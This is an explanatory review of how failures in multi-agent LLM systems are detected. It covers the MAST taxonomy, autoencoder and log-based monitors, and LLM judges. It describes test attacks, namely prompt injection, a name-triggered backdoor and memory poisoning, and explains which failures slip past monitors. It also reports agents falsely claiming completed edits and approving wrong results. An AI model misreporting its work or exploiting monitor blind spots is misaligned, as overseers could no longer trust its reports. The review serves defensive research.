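# Detecting Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems: What Anomaly Detection Covers and Why It Misses Task Verification Failures

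## How do multi-agent systems fail, and what can a monitor observe?

A multi-agent system here is a group of agents that divide a task and exchange messages until the work counts as finished. Each agent is a large language model (LLM) with its own instructions and often its own tools. An orchestrator, which may be ordinary code or another model, decides which agent acts next. Developers use these systems to write software, solve mathematical problems and operate other programs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports failure rates between 41% and 86.7% on popular open-source systems. Some of these failures are silent, meaning that the run misses its goal, for example by returning a wrong answer, without an error message, a crash or any other explicit signal.

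### One run and its trace

In a short example run from the same paper, three agents built with AG2, a programming framework for agents, work on a school math problem. A Problem Solver reasons in words and has no tools, a Coder writes and runs Python, and a Verifier reviews the work of both and is the only agent that can end the run. In the problem, Sara wants a $120 jacket and two pairs of shoes at $100 each. She has $100 saved, has babysat ten times at $5 each time, and earns $10 for every lawn she mows. How many lawns must she mow?

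The Problem Solver calculates that she is $170 short and answers 17. The Verifier names the Coder as the next speaker, and the Coder writes a small program for the same calculation. The program prints 17 and finishes with exit code 0, the usual sign that nothing crashed. The Problem Solver writes that the two methods agree. The Verifier then posts 17 with a marker that ends the run.

The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, model calls, tool calls and results from one run. This one has seven entries. A log from a system in daily use would normally also include each call's duration and the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

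This run reached the correct answer, but the Verifier's last message contains only that answer, so a reader cannot tell whether the Verifier redid the arithmetic or repeated a number it had already seen twice. The Coder's program also rounds down when it divides. If the jacket had cost $125, Sara would have needed to mow 18 lawns, but the program would have printed 17 with the same exit code.

### The MAST taxonomy

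Cemri and colleagues built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) to name the failures in such runs. Six experts read 150 traces from five systems, averaging more than 15,000 lines per trace. They started without a list of failures and used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers label what they see, compare the labels across cases, develop categories from the comparison, and stop when further cases add nothing new. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this work.

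Three annotators then tested the definitions. They labelled five traces independently, argued out their disagreements, and rewrote, merged or dropped modes. They did this for three rounds, 15 traces in all, and ended with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects agreement for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which the annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, so a score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The 0.88 calls for some caution because the same people had just spent about ten hours agreeing on what the definitions meant. A further round on two systems from outside the first study gave 0.79, which is probably a better guide to how well the taxonomy applies to new systems.

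Once the definitions were fixed, OpenAI's o1 model labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems, which make up MAST-Data. The model's agreement with the human experts had a kappa of 0.77. The public copy of the dataset may be smaller, because *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports a download of 1,242 traces. The missing 400 may be the traces that ran on open-weight models, since there were also 400 of those.

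The table gives all 14 modes with the percentages from the third version of the paper.

| Category | Mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | FM-1.1 Disobey task specification | The system violates a stated requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | FM-1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent oversteps its role and behaves like another | 1.5% |
| | FM-1.3 Step repetition | Agents redo steps they have already completed | 15.7% |
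| | FM-1.4 Loss of conversation history | Recent context drops out and an agent falls back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | FM-1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise when they should stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (about 32.3%) | FM-2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason and may lose its progress | 2.2% |
| | FM-2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent meets unclear data and carries on without asking | 6.8% |
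| | FM-2.3 Task derailment | The work drifts away from the objective | 7.4% |
| | FM-2.4 Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something the others need | 0.85% |
| | FM-2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent contributed | 1.9% |
| | FM-2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | FM-3.1 Premature termination | A task or exchange ends before it has met its objectives | 6.2% |
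| | FM-3.2 No or incomplete verification | Agents skip all or part of the check on the outcome | 8.2% |
| | FM-3.3 Incorrect verification | Agents check a result or decision but do not validate it adequately | 9.1% |

The 14 figures add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they are shares of all failure labels, not of runs. One run can carry several labels, so a 9.1% share does not mean that one run in eleven contains a bad check. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes different category shares (41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%). *Maat* (2026) omits individual mode frequencies because the latest revision no longer matched the numbers in its own drafts.

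MAST has gaps, and Cemri and colleagues do not claim that it is exhaustive. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from GitHub and the research literature and sorted them into 65 types. Under its mapping of these types to MAST, 63% of the GitHub episodes and 67% of the literature records belong to types with no MAST counterpart. The exact share is uncertain, since a direct reading of 50 episodes put it at 78% and agreed with the mapping on only 36 of them. Some MAST failure modes also apply only to certain system designs. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), step repetition, loss of history and conversation reset require a shared process and do not occur when each agent holds its own context.

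### Task verification failures

Premature termination includes runs that stop too soon and cases where an agent reports unfinished work as done. In the paper's example, HyperAgent, a team with a planner, a navigator, an editor and an executor, had to repair a bug in the web framework Flask. The editor reported that it had changed a method but had not, and the executor's test script failed because the method still did not accept the new parameter. This failure is frequent in AppWorld, where a supervisor directs agents for e-mail, music and other services without a fixed workflow. Cemri and colleagues suspect that the lack of a fixed workflow makes it hard to recognise when a task is finished.

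The best-known case of incomplete verification is a chess program written by ChatDev, a system that simulates a software company with agents playing the chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester. The program compiled and passed the review phases, but it did not enforce the rules of chess and had bugs that appeared only when it ran, which made it unusable. In the traces, verifiers told to check thoroughly commonly looked only at whether the code compiled or whether any to-do comments remained. The researchers later added a check on the overall objective to ChatDev, which raised its task success by 15.6 percentage points.

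The same thing happens in tasks that take seconds. In one problem, Sally averaged 70 on nine quizzes, and the agents had to use the eight known scores to find the one she forgot. They divided by ten quizzes instead of nine and answered 130, when the correct score is 60. None of the known scores exceeds 100, so a quick look at the answer would have raised doubt.

In incorrect verification, a check takes place but is faulty. In one example, a painter has 12 rooms to paint at 7 hours each and has finished five. One agent answered that 14 hours of work remained. Asked to examine another agent's correct solution of 49 hours, it confirmed each step, objected to a calculation error that did not exist, rated its confidence at 10 out of 10, and kept its own answer.

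The two modes can be hard to tell apart. MetaGPT, another simulated software company, also wrote a chess program, which had movement rules for pawns but only a placeholder comment for the other pieces. Its tests tried one legal move each for pieces such as the knight and bishop, and did not cover the restrictions on how those pieces move. Cemri and colleagues classified this as both incorrect verification and disobeying the task specification, though "incomplete verification" would have fit equally well.

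Most of these examples contain two separate events. For example, an agent miscounts the quizzes, and later no agent notices. FM-3.2 and FM-3.3 name only the later event. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) assigned both MAST modes and origins to its runs, and found five kinds of origin behind incorrect verification alone. In one, a verifier accepts an invented fact. In another, it derives the same wrong decision again from the same inputs. In a third, it validates a solution to the wrong task because a handover between agents corrupted the task. These failures can look very different to a monitor. The first might leave a suspiciously thin review in the trace, the second can leave a long and careful one, and in the third the check itself may be faultless.

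A task can succeed despite faulty verification if the work was right the first time. In ChatDev, incorrect verification occurred in 20% of successful runs and 25% of failed ones, and incomplete verification in 10% of both. In MetaGPT, incorrect verification occurred in 16.7% of successful runs and 27.8% of failed ones. These percentages are consistent with samples of only about thirty runs per system, so the small gaps are weak evidence of a difference, but they do show that successful runs also contain verification failures. *MASIF* (2026) studies errors that did not decide the outcome, in both successful and failed traces.

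### Measurements on newer models

The MAST-Data figures come mostly from systems built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Several measurements from 2026 use newer models, though none uses the same denominator.

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) tested Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs specialised agents, with Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The system solved 18% of the tasks, and 86% of its failures were primarily verification failures. This figure is not comparable with MAST's 23.5%, because an LLM judge picked one primary failure mode for each failed run.

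The changes within the study are more informative. When a controller decided when the system consulted a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, success rose to 48% and verification failures fell to 34% of the remaining failures. The most common failure was now ignored input, at 58%, in which the executor received the advice but did not act on it. Across all the experiments, ignored input made up 17.3% of failures, compared with 1.9% in MAST-Data. Sowietzki and colleagues conclude that a failure profile is a property of the whole system rather than of the models inside it, and their results support this.

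Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, applied MAST to agents that diagnose incidents in cloud software. These were single agents and not teams, so verification here means an agent's check on its own diagnosis. The study compared failed with successful runs:

| Model | Incorrect verification in failed runs | Incorrect verification in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
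| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Step repetition, by contrast, appeared in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 59% of its successful ones. A monitor can easily detect repetition in a trace, but it barely distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. Incorrect verification distinguishes them far better, but detecting it requires knowing that the approved result was wrong.

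Stronger models may also produce fewer signs of failure for a monitor to detect. In 310 traces from the same benchmark, *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* counted 2.6 failure modes per trace for Gemini 3 Flash. Cemri, Pan and Stoica report 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, whose runs tend to collapse in a cascade after one small mismatch. A run with a single isolated fault has fewer side effects that a monitor could notice.

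### What a monitor can observe

MAST is a set of failure categories for analyzing finished traces. According to *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), it does not map observable signals to those categories in real time. A monitor has to start with the signals, which fall into six groups.

**Performance data** are durations, token counts, costs, error codes and the number of model and tool calls. They are easy to collect but include none of the messages' content. A monitor that uses one of them instead of checking the result relies on a performance-based proxy. Such data can still reveal the cause of a failure when the messages obscure it. In 25 Magentic-One runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that the model provider's content filter had rejected a call by the orchestrator, after which the experiment script printed a final answer that no agent had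 produced. The existing labels attributed all 25 failures to an agent, although the HTTP error code pointed to the real cause.

**Text** is what the agents write. A semantic detector turns it into embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning close together. How well this detects failures depends on how a model fails. *MAESTRO* (2026), which tested older and smaller models, found that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite mostly gave incomplete answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing, and GPT-4o-mini tended to give complete answers with wrong facts. An empty answer is easier to notice than a fluent false one, which reads much like a true one.

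**Order and structure** cover who addressed whom, which call followed which, and whether a step occurred. In the lawn-mowing run, the Verifier was told to decide only after both other agents had submitted a solution. A monitor does not need to check the arithmetic to confirm that they did.

**Internal activations** are the numbers a model computes in its layers while it produces text. Reading them requires access to the running model, which customers of a commercial provider usually do not have. Sowietzki and colleagues note that one rival method depends on confidence estimates from inside the model, which their setup could not supply.

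**Tool results** include exit codes, test reports and database replies. An error in them is useful evidence, but a lack of errors is only weak evidence that the task succeeded. Sowietzki and colleagues observed that mistakes on a customer-service benchmark were often semantic or procedural and produced no hard error signal.

**The state of the outside world** is whatever the run was supposed to change, such as a file, a booking or an account balance. In the Flask case, the editor reported a completed edit that was not in the file. Opening the file shows whether the edit was made, provided that someone has specified what the file should contain.

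### Anomaly detection from first principles

An anomaly detector scores how far a run lies from a reference set of runs that its builders took as normal, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. It does not test whether the run's result is right.

Take the duration of a run as the only signal, with invented numbers. The reference runs last 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A simple score is the distance from the mean in standard deviations:

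s(x) = |x − μ| / σ

With a threshold of 3, the detector raises an alarm for runs shorter than 30 seconds or longer than 90. A run that loops for 200 seconds scores 14, but a run in which the verifier approves a wrong result after 62 seconds scores 0.2 and raises no alarm. Practical detectors apply the same principle to many signals at once and use other distances, such as the distance to the most similar reference runs.

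The reference set is hard to obtain. In systems that fail in 41% to 86.7% of runs, an unfiltered sample would contain many failures, and the detector would treat them as normal. Someone must therefore select successful runs, which requires checking their results. Even a set of only successful runs would include careless verification, since ChatDev and MetaGPT succeeded in some runs despite bad checks.

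Choosing a threshold means trading missed failures against false alarms, and three ratios describe the result. Recall is the share of failed runs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of good runs that it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real failure. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs fail, and that the detector flags 60 of these along with 90 good runs. Recall is 60%, the false positive rate is 10%, and precision is 60 out of 150, or 40%. If only 20 of the 1,000 runs fail, the same detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, raises 12 correct alarms and 98 false ones, and precision drops to 11%.

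AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. A value below 0.5 means that failed runs tend to look more normal to the detector than successful ones.

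AUROC also averages over the failures in the test set, so it can be high even when a detector misses one failure mode entirely. If 70% of the failures are loops and the rest are verification failures, a detector that ranks every looping run above every good run but cannot distinguish verification failures from good runs scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Only a breakdown by failure mode would show that the detector misses verification failures.

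*MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for anomaly detection in multi-agent systems, makes such a breakdown possible by using fixed rules to map the error code of each failed action to a MAST mode. It also adds categories for the limits of a single agent and for errors that spread from an earlier step. But the labels are narrower than their names suggest. For example, a tool call whose only fault is a missing message counts as incomplete verification, which is very different from failing to test a chess program against the rules of chess.

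## Which failures show up in performance data and in the agents' text?

Performance data and the agents' text are the two signals that developers can most easily collect. In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) compare them on the same runs, using a monitoring framework that trains one anomaly detector on performance data, another on text, and a third on both. They tested the detectors on hallucinations, biased answers and several kinds of attack, but none of the tests targeted verification failures. Performance data worked best when a failure made a run longer or more repetitive, and text worked better when an attack changed the facts the agents worked from.

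### Turning a run into numbers

LumiMAS first records a run as a list of events in time order. An event marks the start or end of the whole application or of one agent's work, a call to a language model, the use of a tool, or an error. Each event carries its own data, which for a model call includes the input, output, duration and token counts. Most frameworks for building agents expose such events, and the researchers ran the logger on two of them, CrewAI and LangGraph.

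LumiMAS computes 35 numbers from these events for each agent's stretch of work. Seven cover time, such as the total duration and the gaps between an agent's steps. Fourteen cover tools, iterations and tokens. Eight cover outputs and actions, including the length of the final output, the number of repeated actions and how often the word "Error" appears. The last six cover processing speed, model versions, and the length and complexity of the input. All 35 are performance-based proxies. The length of the final output comes closest to a test of completeness, but a long answer can still lack what the user asked for.

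A small sentence-embedding model converts each text output from an agent's language model into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Each run yields two sequences, one containing performance figures for each agent and the other containing the embedding of each model output.

### How an autoencoder raises an alarm

The detectors for both sequences are autoencoders, neural networks with two halves. The encoder compresses the input into a shorter list of numbers, the latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the input from it. In a travel-planning application with three agents, for example, the performance figures come to 105 numbers if each agent works once, and the latent vector holds 64. Because runs vary in length, both halves use LSTM (long short-term memory) layers, which process a sequence step by step and retain information from earlier steps.

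Training minimises the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original values and the rebuilt ones:

ℓ = d(X′, X) = (1/N) Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here X is the sequence of features from one run, X′ is the decoder's reconstruction, and N is the number of values. The network trains only on runs the researchers treat as normal. Since the latent vector cannot store every detail, the network must rely on regularities in those runs. It reconstructs a run less accurately when the run breaks these regularities, so the error is high. This error serves as the anomaly score.

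In an invented example, each run has two features, tokens and seconds, and the latent vector is a single number. Every normal run takes two seconds per thousand tokens, so the runs lie on a straight line, and a run's position along that line is enough to recover both values. A run with 3,000 tokens and 6 seconds is reconstructed exactly. A run with 3,000 tokens and 12 seconds lies off the line, so it is reconstructed as the closest point on the line, 5,400 tokens and 10.8 seconds. With tokens counted in thousands, the error is (2.4² + 1.2²) / 2 = 3.6.

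A run with 30,000 tokens and 60 seconds is ten times the size of the normal run but lies on the same line, so a linear autoencoder rebuilds it with zero error. A low error therefore shows only that the network can rebuild a run, not that the run is normal. Practical autoencoders have this weakness too. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) warns that the assumption that anomalies are harder to reconstruct can fail even when the training data contain no anomalies. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) cites work by Bouman and Heskes in which autoencoders accurately rebuilt anomalies that lay between groups of normal data or beyond their edges.

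The combined detector is meant to identify cases where what the agents write does not fit how they behave. It concatenates the two latent vectors and trains another autoencoder, made of linear layers, on the result. For the travel planner, the combined vector has 96 numbers, 64 from the performance data and 32 from the text. The loss has the same form as before, but this autoencoder reconstructs the latent vectors rather than the original features, so it cannot recover anything the first two encoders dropped.

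### Seven applications and five kinds of failure

Solomon and colleagues used five applications on CrewAI and two on LangGraph. They attacked three of the CrewAI applications:

- **Direct prompt injection** puts malicious instructions in the user's input. The target was the travel planner, which writes a seven-day guide. One version forced the model to produce badly formatted output, so that the agent kept failing to read it and used up time and tokens (exhaustion). Another added false information to the request. The last was a backdoor, an instruction that took effect only for an agent with a certain name.
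- **Indirect prompt injection** hides instructions in outside material. Five agents had to write an Instagram post about a product, and a malicious website lured them into following deceptive links again and again.
- **Memory poisoning** puts false entries in a database that the agents consult. The target was a team of three agents that analyse home inspection reports and estimate repair costs.

Hallucination and bias are harder to provoke on demand, so the researchers built an application for each. In HalluCheck, one agent answers a question about a short passage, another decides whether the passage supports the answer, and a third tries to guess the question from the answer. In BiasCheck, one agent answers multiple-choice questions designed to expose stereotypes, another reviews the answer, and a third decides whether the question's passage contains enough information to answer it. The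 researchers tested the LangGraph applications, an adapted travel planner and a story writer called GenFic, only with direct injection.

For each application, the team simulated more than 2,000 benign runs. The validation and test sets each had 200 runs, half of which contained a failure. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini or o3-mini, two small, older OpenAI models.

The researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on the validation set. So although the autoencoders train only on benign runs, the threshold depends on 100 labelled examples of the same failure that appears in the test. A developer without such examples would have to choose the threshold another way and would probably get worse results.

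### The results

The table shows results for GPT-4o mini agents on CrewAI, averaged over five training runs. It covers LumiMAS's detectors, a GPT-4o judge and the log monitor from *LogBERT* (2021), which uses only the order of events. Each cell gives accuracy, recall and false positive rate.

| Failure | Performance data | Text | Combined | LogBERT | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.755 / 0.638 / 0.128 | 0.716 / 0.632 / 0.200 | 0.765 / 0.646 / 0.116 | 0.506 / 0.422 / 0.410 | 0.574 / 0.212 / 0.064 |
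| Bias | 0.586 / 0.634 / 0.462 | 0.612 / 0.666 / 0.442 | 0.664 / 0.654 / 0.326 | 0.508 / 0.886 / 0.870 | 0.907 / 0.926 / 0.112 |
| Direct injection (mean of three) | 0.713 / 0.826 / 0.400 | 0.815 / 0.865 / 0.234 | 0.802 / 0.842 / 0.238 | 0.572 / 0.868 / 0.724 | 0.705 / 0.903 / 0.492 |
| Indirect injection | 0.943 / 0.972 / 0.086 | 0.910 / 0.912 / 0.092 | 0.941 / 0.942 / 0.060 | 0.959 / 0.970 / 0.052 | 0.547 / 0.966 / 0.872 |
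| Memory poisoning | 0.523 / 0.800 / 0.754 | 0.715 / 0.712 / 0.282 | 0.477 / 0.608 / 0.654 | 0.734 / 0.864 / 0.396 | 0.797 / 0.890 / 0.296 |

Half the test runs contain a failure, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign runs that raise no alarm. Chance accuracy is therefore 0.5, and a detector that flags every run also scores 0.5. Recall alone can be misleading. For example, LogBERT caught 89% of the biased runs but also flagged 87% of the unbiased ones.

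### When performance data work and when text does

Indirect injection made the agents loop, which added time, calls and tokens. The performance detector identified this with an accuracy of 0.943. The exhaustion version of direct injection had a similar effect. The detector caught every such run but also flagged 40% of the travel planner's benign runs, so its accuracy was only 0.800.

Memory poisoning has no comparable side effect. The agents look up a fact, read it and write their report as usual, but the fact is false. The performance detector flagged 80% of the poisoned runs and 75% of the clean ones, so its flags are almost useless for telling them apart. The text detector did better, scoring 0.715, because the false entries changed the agents' wording. It also did better on the backdoor attack, scoring 0.725 compared with 0.589 for the performance detector.

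Neither performance data nor the agents' text helped much in detecting bias. Solomon and colleagues suggest that bias comes from the model's training data, so biased and unbiased runs have similar characteristics. BiasCheck probably makes detection harder, because stereotyped and fair answers are chosen from the same three options.

Performance data was slightly better than text for detecting hallucinations (0.755 against 0.716), though both detectors missed more than a third of the affected runs. This result may not carry over to other systems, because the team built HalluCheck partly to show how a hallucination affects features such as running time.

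With o3-mini as the agents' model, some of these contrasts disappeared or reversed. Accuracy on hallucination dropped to 0.620 for performance data and 0.555 for text, possibly because o3-mini's shorter exchanges left less material to analyse. On bias, performance data rose from 0.586 to 0.805, while text reached only 0.585. For memory poisoning, text still led performance data, by 0.670 to 0.585. (The printed false positive rates for those two, 0.470 and 0.670, do not fit the accuracies beside them, which imply about 0.35 and 0.50.)

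Detection also depended on the application. When the researchers injected misinformation on LangGraph, performance data scored 0.980 on the story writer but 0.610 on the travel planner, even though the agents used the same model. A developer therefore cannot tell from the type of failure alone which signal will reveal it, and has to test both performance data and the agents' text on their own system.

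LumiMAS's text detector also compares an agent's outputs with outputs from earlier runs but not with the task, so a fluent answer to a slightly different question could pass. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), a detector for agents' plans, addresses this by training on pairs of tasks and plans to learn both whether a plan fits its task and whether its steps form a normal sequence. In its experiments, standard anomaly detection on ready-made embeddings was insufficient for validating plans. That result concerns plans rather than finished work, but it suggests that LumiMAS's text detector could improve if the task were part of its input.

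### Why combining the signals can make detection worse

On memory poisoning, the detector that used both signals did worse than a detector using either signal alone. Its accuracy was 0.477, slightly below chance.

Part of the reason may be how LumiMAS joins the signals. In the real-estate application, 64 of the 96 joined numbers come from the performance data, so about two thirds of the terms in the reconstruction error come from the signal that carried almost no information about this attack. The network's latent vector also has 96 numbers, as many as its input, so the network doesn't have to compress the input. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the HalluCheck version has an even larger latent vector relative to its input (128 numbers for an input of 80) and gave the best result on hallucination.

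Solomon and colleagues also tried early fusion, which joins the raw features before any autoencoder processes them. Accuracy rose from 0.477 to 0.719 on memory poisoning, from 0.802 to 0.854 on direct injection, and from 0.941 to 0.982 on indirect injection. It fell from 0.765 to 0.677 on hallucination and from 0.664 to 0.613 on bias.

Averaged across the seven scenarios (counting each direct injection separately), the text detector alone did better than the original combined detector, at least with GPT-4o mini. Its accuracy was 0.771 and its false positive rate 0.245, compared with 0.750 and 0.267 for the original combination and 0.793 and 0.233 for the early-fusion version. The original combination did beat LogBERT and the GPT-4o judges, and the researchers describe it as the most stable of their three detectors. But these averages do not support making it the default choice, especially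 since the text detector is simpler.

### LogBERT and the order of events

LogBERT comes from ordinary software monitoring. It reduces each log entry to a log key, which stands for a type of event, and treats a run as a sentence of these keys. During training it hides some keys at random and learns to predict them from the keys on both sides. A second training objective pulls the representations of normal sequences towards a common centre, so that they lie inside a small sphere.

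To decide whether a new log is normal, LogBERT again hides some of its keys and predicts which ones could fill the gaps. *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (2023) explains that a hidden key counts as anomalous if it is not among the predicted candidates, and that a sequence raises an alarm if it has more than a set number of anomalous keys. For their comparison, Solomon and colleagues used the hidden-key task to train LogBERT on each application's benign event sequences.

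On indirect injection, LogBERT had an accuracy of 0.959, the highest of any method in the table, because repeated link-following changes the sequence of events. It was near chance on hallucination and bias, where the agents take the usual steps and only their content is wrong. On hallucination, its false positive rate also varied widely across the five training runs, with a mean of 0.410 and a standard deviation of 0.520, so some versions flagged nearly every normal run and others almost none.

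The memory poisoning result is harder to explain. LogBERT scored 0.734, slightly above the text detector, without using any of the text. Solomon and colleagues think the text detector did better than performance data because the attack is textual, but LogBERT's score suggests that the false entries also changed what the agents did next. For instance, the agents may have made extra searches.

### What the LLM judges added

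The LLM judge was GPT-4o, prompted to look for hallucination, bias, direct injection, indirect injection and memory poisoning. It read each agent's input and output and labelled them as anomalous or benign. In a second version, an agent with web search and scraping tools did the same job.

The judge did best on bias, with an accuracy of 0.907 against 0.664 for the combined detector. A language model can detect a stereotype from the meaning of an answer, even when the answer's length and timing are ordinary. A specialised classifier for toxic language reached only 0.550 because it flagged 87% of the unbiased runs.

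The judge detected only 21% of the runs affected by hallucination. It detected 97% of those affected by indirect injection, but it also flagged 87% of the benign runs. These false alarms may come from the prompt, which defines hallucination to include any information that the input does not contain or imply. An Instagram post based on web research will contain plenty of such information. The agent with search tools could look these claims up, but its false positive rate was still 66%.

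GPT-4o mini was a better judge on average than the larger GPT-4o, scoring 0.738 over the seven scenarios against 0.706. It reached 0.858 on memory poisoning, the highest score of any method in the study, but did worse than GPT-4o on bias, at 0.821.

For hallucination, the team also tried consistency checking, in which each agent repeats its task and the monitor compares the original answer with the majority answer. With three repetitions, it caught 83% of the affected runs and flagged 46% of the good ones. With five, it caught 84% and flagged 47%, but took nearly twice as long.

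### Time and token costs

LumiMAS's combined detector took 0.057 seconds per run on average, compared with 8.4 seconds for the LLM judge, the fastest of the language-model methods. LogBERT took less than 0.01 seconds. In an experiment with ten agents, the combined detector took 0.157 seconds. Training takes a little over an hour on an ordinary processor, and checking a run uses no tokens.

The judge used roughly 2,200 to 6,600 tokens per run. For the judge with tools, Solomon and colleagues report 1.25 million to 9.9 million tokens. These figures seem too high for running times of 10 to 35 seconds, so they may be totals for all 200 test runs. If so, the judge with tools used about 6,300 to 49,500 tokens per run.

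The comparison leaves out the cost of the reference set. A judge can start with a prompt, whereas the autoencoders first need benign runs of the application, more than 2,000 in this study. Collecting these runs costs little for a system that already runs thousands of times a day, but for a new system it could cost more than a long period of judging.

LumiMAS also offers a compromise in which a language model reads the log after the detector raises an alarm and labels the run as benign or as one of the five failure types. A benign label cancels the alarm. This filter cut the false positive rate by about 60% on average. LumiMAS describes the loss of recall as slight, but it varied. For injected misinformation on the travel planner, the filter lowered the combined detector's false positive rate from 27% to 7% and its recall from 90% to 75%. It also raised the time per run from under a tenth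 of a second to almost 13 seconds. The filter has no label for incomplete or badly checked work, so it might well cancel a correct alarm about a verification failure.

### What the study tested and what it only mapped

Solomon and colleagues list the MAST failure modes that they think their attacks and hallucinations resemble. They also say which modes each detector should be sensitive to. The table shows both side by side.

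| MAST mode | Detector they expect to respond | Test they link to it |
|---|---|---|
| FM-1.1 Disobey task specification | Text | Direct injection (exhaustion), indirect injection |
| FM-1.2 Disobey role specification | Text | Direct injection (backdoor) |
| FM-1.3 Step repetition | Performance data | Direct injection (exhaustion), indirect injection |
| FM-1.4 Loss of conversation history | Text | Direct injection (misinformation), memory poisoning, hallucination |
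| FM-1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | None named | None |
| FM-2.1 Conversation reset | Performance data and text | Hallucination, indirect injection |
| FM-2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | Not explicitly modelled | None |
| FM-2.3 Task derailment | Text | All types except bias |
| FM-2.4 Information withholding | None named | Direct and indirect injection |
| FM-2.5 Ignored other agent's input | None named | Direct and indirect injection, memory poisoning |
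| FM-2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | Text | Memory poisoning, hallucination |
| FM-3.1 Premature termination | Performance data | None |
| FM-3.2 No or incomplete verification | Not explicitly modelled | None |
| FM-3.3 Incorrect verification | Not explicitly modelled | None |

The MAST modes in the last column are matched by analogy, since the study did not label its test runs with them. Some analogies are close, such as step repetition, which does occur when an attack makes an agent follow links in a loop. Others are loose, such as the one between a false database entry and an agent that loses its conversation history. Bias, one of the five failure types in the tests, is not matched to any mode.

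Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors do not model the failures at the bottom of the table, FM-2.2, FM-3.2 and FM-3.3. They write that detecting these typically requires explicit reasoning about whether the task is complete or the output valid, though unusual token counts or durations might reveal them indirectly. They group all three under task verification, although MAST classifies FM-2.2 as a failure of coordination between agents.

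Premature termination is easier to overlook, because the researchers say that performance data are sensitive to it. None of their tests stopped a run early, though, and the attacks that performance data caught best made runs longer. Performance data could plausibly reveal a run that stops after one of three agents has worked, because it will be short and cheap. But a run that stops just before its last check may fall well within the normal range of durations.

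HalluCheck comes closest to testing verification. Its second agent is a verifier, and accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one counts as a hallucination. Under MAST, both would be incorrect verification. The hallucination row in the results therefore mixes some verification errors with wrong answers and badly guessed questions. When a run has both a wrong answer and a careless verifier, either could have triggered the alarm. Finding out which would require comparing runs where the verifier approved a wrong answer with runs where it rejected one.

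### What "benign" meant in the tests

In HalluCheck and BiasCheck, the researchers compared the agents' answers with known correct ones. For the travel planner, Instagram writer, real-estate team and story writer, the appendices describe no check that the agents finished their task, and a run counts as benign if nobody attacked it.

Because the reference data was unfiltered, the detectors may have learned to accept some failures as normal. The test sets also treat every run without an attack as normal, so if the travel planner returns only five days of a seven-day guide and the detector flags the run, the evaluation counts this correct alarm as false. Some of the 40% of benign travel plans that the performance detector flagged could be such failures, but nobody can know how many without checking the plans. The number might not be small, given the failure rates that Cemri and colleagues measured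 in other systems.

### Evidence from other detectors

Other studies have tested similar signals with different detectors. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025), Pathak, Kumar and colleagues recorded runs from a stock-market assistant with three agents and a research-writing assistant with nine. They reduced each run to 16 features, including token counts, durations, prompt lengths and the number of steps, agents and tools. They labeled a run anomalous if it left the path an expert expected, called any agent or tool more than once, or recorded an error.

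One of their detectors, support vector data description (SVDD), draws the smallest sphere around the normal runs and flags whatever lies outside. Its accuracy was 96% on the stock-market runs and 90% on the research-writing runs. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees and needs labelled failures for training, reached 98% and 95%. These scores are much higher than LumiMAS's, but the task was easier because the labelling rule treats any repeated call as a failure, and the features include both the total number of steps and the number of different steps. The difference between these two counts is nearly enough to identify a repetition. Step and tool counts were among the most influential features.

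On the stock-market runs, SVDD missed 16 of 438 anomalies, and XGBoost missed 13 of the same 16. Pathak and colleagues found that runs that took a shorter, wrong path without loops or errors were hard to detect because their feature values resembled those of normal runs. Performance data may therefore not reveal a run that ends early.

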